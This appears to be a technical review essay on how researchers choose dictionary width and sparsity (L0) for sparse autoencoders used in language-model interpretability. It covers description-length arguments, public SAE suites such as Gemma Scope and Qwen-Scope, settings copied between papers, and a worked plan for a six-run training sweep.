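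Absorption is harder to prevent this way. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, 10% of tokens are about animals and 2% are about birds. Coding an "animal" latent and a "bird" latent separately takes 0.610 bits. Replacing "animal" with "animal other than a bird" reduces this to 0.544, so minimising description length favours absorption, just as minimising L0 does. Their solution is a code that records the "bird" latent only when the "animal" latent is on. This code is always shorter than the absorbed version, though only slightly in this example, at 0.541 bits. They suggest building such hierarchies into the SAE itself.

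### Somebody has to choose the tolerance

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that description length can't select L0 at a given width, because the comparison requires nearly equal errors. When the width is fixed, a higher L0 generally means a lower error, so the error tolerance already determines the lowest acceptable L0. Description length can still choose between widths, each with its own L0. The objection is correct for the method as Ayonrinde and colleagues describe it, and it matters most to someone who can train only one width. Decoder similarity, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose as a guide to L0, doesn't require equal errors.

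One way to compare SAEs with unequal errors is to count the bits needed to correct those errors too. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) adds these to the bits needed to name the active units, send their values, and send a share of the dictionary. An SAE that explains less needs more bits for corrections.

Fel and colleagues used this measure on DINOv3, the successor to the vision model that Hindupur and colleagues studied. Their SAEs group latents into blocks that switch on together, so one block can hold a concept with several dimensions. Naming the active blocks takes fewer bits than naming each active latent. If 32 active latents out of 32,768 form blocks of four, the sender names 8 blocks out of 8,192, which takes 89 bits instead of 362. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest codes, and these were shorter than the codes from single directions at every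 width and sparsity tested. This is evidence about how to structure a dictionary, and the experiment would be worth repeating on language models.

Even with this fuller count, Fel and colleagues needed a tolerance to avoid counting detail that nobody needs. They set it by degrading DINOv3's activation vectors and checking when its performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until the vectors had lost about 20% of their variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only if the vectors lost no more than about 10%. The tolerance therefore depends on the task, and which SAE has the shortest code may also depend on it.

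The shortest code also may not use the model's own features. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if the SAE with the lowest possible reconstruction error at a given L0 is polysemantic, any monosemantic SAE with the same error needs a higher L0.

In the simplest setting that Mencattini and colleagues consider, concepts are perpendicular, equally strong and either on or off. The L0 and error of a monosemantic SAE then add up to the average number of active concepts. If that number is 3, a monosemantic SAE with an L0 of 2 has an error of 1. If another SAE with the same L0 reaches an error of 0.5 by giving common combinations of concepts their own latents, a monosemantic SAE would need an L0 of at least 2.5 to match it. Mencattini and colleagues also started a small SAE close to the monosemantic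 solution, and it moved towards latents that mix concepts as training reduced the error.

The theorem concerns the number of active latents, not bits, so it doesn't directly apply to description length. But the example of A and B shows the same pressure, since a combined latent shortens the code once the two features occur together often enough.

### What SAE evaluation leaves out

Conciseness is one of several qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these into a framework of explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They find that researchers judge SAEs mainly on accuracy, measured by reconstruction error or downstream loss, and on simplicity, usually measured by L0. Researchers also value falsifiable predictions and results that hold on new data.

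Interpretability methods generally do less to connect separate observations or derive general laws about neural networks. The neglected virtue most relevant to choosing settings is being hard to vary, an idea that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if changing any of its parts makes it worse. Braun and colleagues observed that some SAE latents barely affect the language model's output. An SAE with such latents can fall short of this standard, because those latents could be different without changing the model's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also see the habit of widening the dictionary or raising L0 without a clear reason as a sign of ad hoc explanation.

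They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here is the probability of the observed data given the explanation. This definition could in principle determine L0. Suppose we measure complexity in bits and treat the SAE's errors as random noise of equal size in all 768 dimensions of the activation vector. Activating a 33rd latent out of 32,768 adds about 17 bits, which is worthwhile only if the latent lowers the squared error by at least 3%. With 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, a reduction of 1% is enough. But real errors don't fit this noise assumption, and a different one would give a different L0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to ensure that SAE explanations are hard to vary.

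The framework gives a reason to measure simplicity in bits, to justify each increase in width, and perhaps to train on the model's output so that latents with no effect on it disappear. It doesn't determine a particular width or L0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length has already solved the problems of unwanted feature splitting, choosing a width and making the explanation unique. This claim goes well beyond the evidence from digits and small worked examples, and Ayonrinde is the first author of both papers. Uniqueness is especially doubtful, because two SAEs trained from different seeds could have different latents and equally short codes.

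### Letting the task decide

Leask and colleagues instead take the pragmatic view that the settings should suit the task. The explanatory-virtues framework is compatible with this, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi count success on practical tasks as one kind of fruitfulness and accept that researchers with different goals will weigh the virtues differently.

A task gives a clear result without anyone having to decide how to encode an activation or model an error. For someone who wants to detect harmful prompts, the accuracy of the detector is better evidence than the number of bits. But a task tests only the parts of the SAE that it uses. Probing, for example, doesn't use the decoder. Success on one task may also be weak evidence of success on another.

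Description length is more useful when a researcher wants to discover concepts that nobody has named, because it needs no labels. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be a limit on how much the language model's prediction loss rises when it uses the SAE's reconstruction. A researcher could accept a 1% increase in that loss, train SAEs of several widths to meet the limit, and keep the one with the shortest description. Choosing 1% would still be a practical judgement.

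## How do researchers choose the settings in practice?

Most researchers who use SAEs download one that someone else has trained, or train their own with settings copied from earlier work, rather than deriving the settings from a theory or searching for them. A few teams behind large public releases have therefore set the width and L0 for much of the field.

### The public suites

*Gemma Scope* (2024) is Google DeepMind's suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, using two widths at each of four places in all 32 layers. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a successor to *Gemma Scope* in December, and the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) lists SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. In 2026, *Qwen-Scope* and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* added suites for Alibaba's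 Qwen models, the second for Qwen3-Instruct.

The widths and token counts for Gemma Scope come from Google's model card, which AlphaNeural's *gemma scope* reproduces. Those for Gemma Scope 2 come from Google's model page *gemma scope 2 4b it*.

| Suite | Language models | Non-linearity | Width | L0 | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | JumpReLU | 16k to 1M | Several, with a default near 100 | 4, 8 or 16 billion tokens, depending on width |
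| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 32k, 128k | Set directly as K | SlimPajama, an open data set |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | JumpReLU | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1M | 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 | Google's own |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | JumpReLU | 16k, 65k | 80 or 160 | 5, 7 or 9 billion tokens, depending on the model |

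The teams tend to explain their non-linearity more fully than their L0. He and colleagues chose TopK because it lets a researcher set L0 in advance and then track the error. After training, they replaced the ranking with a threshold that lets K latents fire on average, so a latent no longer stays off merely because others are stronger. They trained autoencoders of two widths because some studies, such as those of feature splitting, need dictionaries of different sizes.

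*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason for using JumpReLU but none for its L0 values of 80 and 160. In its tests, doubling L0 had little effect on the variance explained but usually preserved the language model's predictions better. The paper also steers two models towards refusing requests, using one latent in each, so the experiment doesn't show which L0 is better for steering.

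Google trained its 16k-wide Gemma Scope SAEs on 4 billion tokens and its million-wide ones on 16 billion, which is four times as many tokens for 64 times as many latents. If the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-4 holds here, the widest SAEs would need about 15 times as many tokens as the narrow ones to train to convergence. So either the narrow SAEs were trained on more tokens than they needed, or the widest were trained on too few.

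For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind added a penalty that discourages latents from firing too often, and Matryoshka training, which it says helps SAEs detect more useful concepts. It recommends a width of 64k or 256k and the middle range of L0, 30–60, as "useful for most tasks", but says the best choice may depend on the use.

### Copying a number

Smaller projects often take L0 from earlier work. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) follows the recipe from dictionary_learning, an open-source library for training SAEs. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) follows OpenAI's TopK recipe, but selects latents with BatchTopK and changes how the encoder scores them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also fix k in advance.

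| Paper | Language model | k | Width | Training vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | Pythia-70M | 32 | 16,384 | 200 million |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 131,072 | 500 million |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | Qwen3-8B | 80 | 65,536 | 500 million |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | Qwen3.5-9B | 128 | 65,536 | 1 billion |

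The last three papers study models of similar size, yet their k varies by a factor of two, and the widest dictionary has the smallest k. Researchers who copy a k assume that the right value changes little between models, layers and widths.

How much the choice of settings matters depends on what the SAE is used for. *Your LLM, Your Style* uses its SAEs only to interpret its steering directions and steers with the original directions, so a bad SAE would make the explanation unreliable but wouldn't affect the steering. *Beyond Token Scale* compares five kinds of SAE with the same k, which is fair if they would rank the same at other values of k. That isn't guaranteed, since Matryoshka SAEs lost much of their lead in SAEBench at L0 values above 200.

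Researchers who download an SAE also inherit its settings. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the "canonical" Gemma Scope SAEs, whose L0 is close to 100. It explains that they "are believed to be reasonably useful", citing the suite's download page. The suite had no canonical transcoders, so the researchers picked some by hand, and those for the first 11 layers have L0 values from 70 to 115. *Gemma Scope* reports, though, that at the same L0, its transcoders harm the model's predictions more than its SAEs for MLP outputs do.

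Some researchers release SAEs without claiming that the settings are good. For example, *a bunch of matryoshka saes* presents SAEs that are 32k wide and trained on 750 million tokens, and says that their settings are largely unoptimised and that better ones probably exist.

### Aiming for a level of reconstruction

Gadgil and colleagues chose settings that explained close to 90% of the variance, so that their SAEs would be usable in practice. On GELU-1L, a one-layer model with 3.1 million parameters, they searched over learning rate, width and sparsity penalty. Among the settings closest to 90%, they took the one with the smallest L0. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, they kept the same learning rate and width (about 16,000) and varied only the sparsity, so the width of the Gemma SAE was chosen on a model several hundred times smaller.

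This rule is easy to state and takes little compute, but it assumes that every paper calculates variance explained the same way. Gadgil et al. calculate it for each entry of the activation vector, measured around that entry's average, and then take the mean over all entries. He et al. divide the squared error by the squared length of the whole vector, without subtracting an average. An SAE that outputs the average activation vector for every token scores zero by the first formula. If the average vector accounts for half the squared length, the same SAE scores 50% by the second.

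In a model with massive activations, an SAE can score above 90% on a pooled measure of variance explained by reconstructing a single direction. In other models, 90% may be out of reach. According to Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4, about 18% of the variance stays unexplained at k = 128, however wide the dictionary.

Researchers who use an L1 penalty sometimes tune the penalty and accept whatever L0 results. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, tried four penalty weights on validation data and selected one that gave an L0 between 219 and 301. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the right L0 for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B is about the same. The SAEs explained over 99% of the variance. But those for Qwen2.5-7B had 114,688 latents and only 300,000–420,000 training tokens, while Koriagin and colleagues needed about 160 million different vectors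 for a similar width on Llama-3.1 8B. With so little data, a high L0 and a high explained variance are only weak evidence that the SAEs were well trained.

### Sweeps, inspection and leaving it to the user

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a sweep with three seeds for each L0 and judged the sparse autoencoders by probing for labelled concepts. This kind of sweep comes closer to testing what researchers want, but it relies on the labelled concepts being a fair sample of those the researcher cares about.

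Sweeps take a lot of compute because every value of L0 needs its own training runs. Shorter runs might reduce this, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on only 5 million tokens already did well at probing. However, they ran the language model over the full stream of text and kept 1% of the activation vectors. This saved little of the compute needed to run the model, and the vectors came from more varied text than a 5-million-token sample would contain. The latents were also far from stable, so a team that used short runs to choose L0 would have to train the chosen SAE again before interpreting its latents.

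Some researchers choose settings by inspecting latents by hand, which requires no labels. Anthropic picked the penalty weight for its Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders this way, and Google advises users to browse latents on Neuronpedia, a website that shows where each latent fires, before choosing a width and L0. People who do this will notice latents that respond to unrelated topics, but they will probably miss absorption.

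Google also offers SAEs with small, medium and large L0 values, which leaves the decision to the user. This is sensible if the best L0 depends on the task, but it works only for users who can tell which SAE is better. Users who can't will probably take the recommended one, so an L0 of 30–60 could become a default, as 100 did.

### What the survey of public SAEs found

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at every SAE that appears both on Neuronpedia and in SAELens, another open-source library, and has a recorded L0. Most had an L0 below 100. Their own experiments pointed to an L0 of 200–250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so they infer that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

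The first half of this argument is solid, and none of the L0 values in the table above exceeds 160. The inference is weaker because it applies an estimate based mainly on one layer of one model to SAEs of many widths, trained on many models and on different parts of the layer. Even if a correct L0 exists, it could well be lower for the output of one attention block than for the whole residual stream. The survey also counts each SAE once, however many people use it, so a suite of hundreds of SAEs far outweighs a single popular one.

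The popularity of low L0 values is weak evidence for them if many teams copied the values from the same few sources. The range recommended for Gemma Scope 2 is at most 30% of the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate would give if it carried over to Gemma 3. Testing SAEs with an L0 of 50 and 200 on the same Gemma 3 layer would be a simple way to find out whether the difference matters there.

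### A worked decision

Suppose a team has a language model with 2 billion parameters, enough compute for six SAE training runs, and a probing task, such as recognising prompts that ask for medical advice.

Before training any SAEs, a team should fit a linear probe to the activation vectors at each layer. If the probe is accurate enough and detection is the only goal, the team doesn't need an SAE. If it also wants to see which concepts the detector relies on, it can train SAEs on the layer where the probe did best, as *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* did. It should also test any SAEs already released for its model. The team should divide its labelled texts into three sets: one to fit the classifiers, one to choose between SAEs, and one to hold back for the final test.

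I would not spend any of the six runs comparing non-linearities, because the differences between them are small. BatchTopK is a practical choice because it doesn't require extra runs to tune a penalty weight. Using a width of 32,768 and training on 500 million tokens would match the main experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The team could also start each run with many active latents and lower the number over the first 10% of training, as He and colleagues do, because SAEs that start with too few may not recover.

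Gadgil and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one H100 GPU to train an SAE with 16,000 latents on 800 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations, and about 60 hours to train an SAE eight times as wide. Interpolating between these times gives an estimate of about 11 hours for each planned run, or just under three days for all six.

| Run | L0 | Seed | What it would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | A | Whether a typical low value is enough |
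| 2 | 100 | A | Whether the usual default does better |
| 3 | 200 | A | Whether accuracy is still rising |
| 4 | 400 | A | Whether accuracy has begun to fall |
| 5 | The best of the four | B | How much the score changes by chance |
| 6 | The second best | B | Whether the order of the top two holds |

Researchers can run two checks without further training. They can score a random SAE with the same width and L0 as a baseline, and they can compare the average similarity between dictionary columns at an L0 of 50 and an L0 of 200 for signs that features are blending together.

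Say the first four runs have accuracies of 0.78, 0.81, 0.84 and 0.83 (these numbers are invented). The second seed gives 0.82 at an L0 of 200 and 0.85 at 400. The averages are 0.83 and 0.84, but two runs with the same L0 differ by 0.02, so the team can't tell which value is better. It should choose 200, because it then has half as many latents to look up for each token. The gap between 50 and 200 is more likely to be real, though the team ran each lower value only once. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.012, so more labelled texts might help more than a seventh run.

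If the first four scores are nearly equal, the team should change the plan. It could choose an L0 of 50 and use the last two runs to train dictionaries of 65,536 latents, one at an L0 of 50 and one at 100, because the best L0 may depend on the width.

With two seeds at an L0 of 200, the team can also count how many latents appear in both, and it should be wary of building an explanation on a latent that appears in only one. The runs wouldn't test the dictionary columns, so if the team wants to steer the model, it would have to test steering separately. The team also wouldn't know whether 200 is right for other layers, or for concepts that its task doesn't test. Even a clear peak at 200 wouldn't establish that the model represents about 200 features on a typical token.
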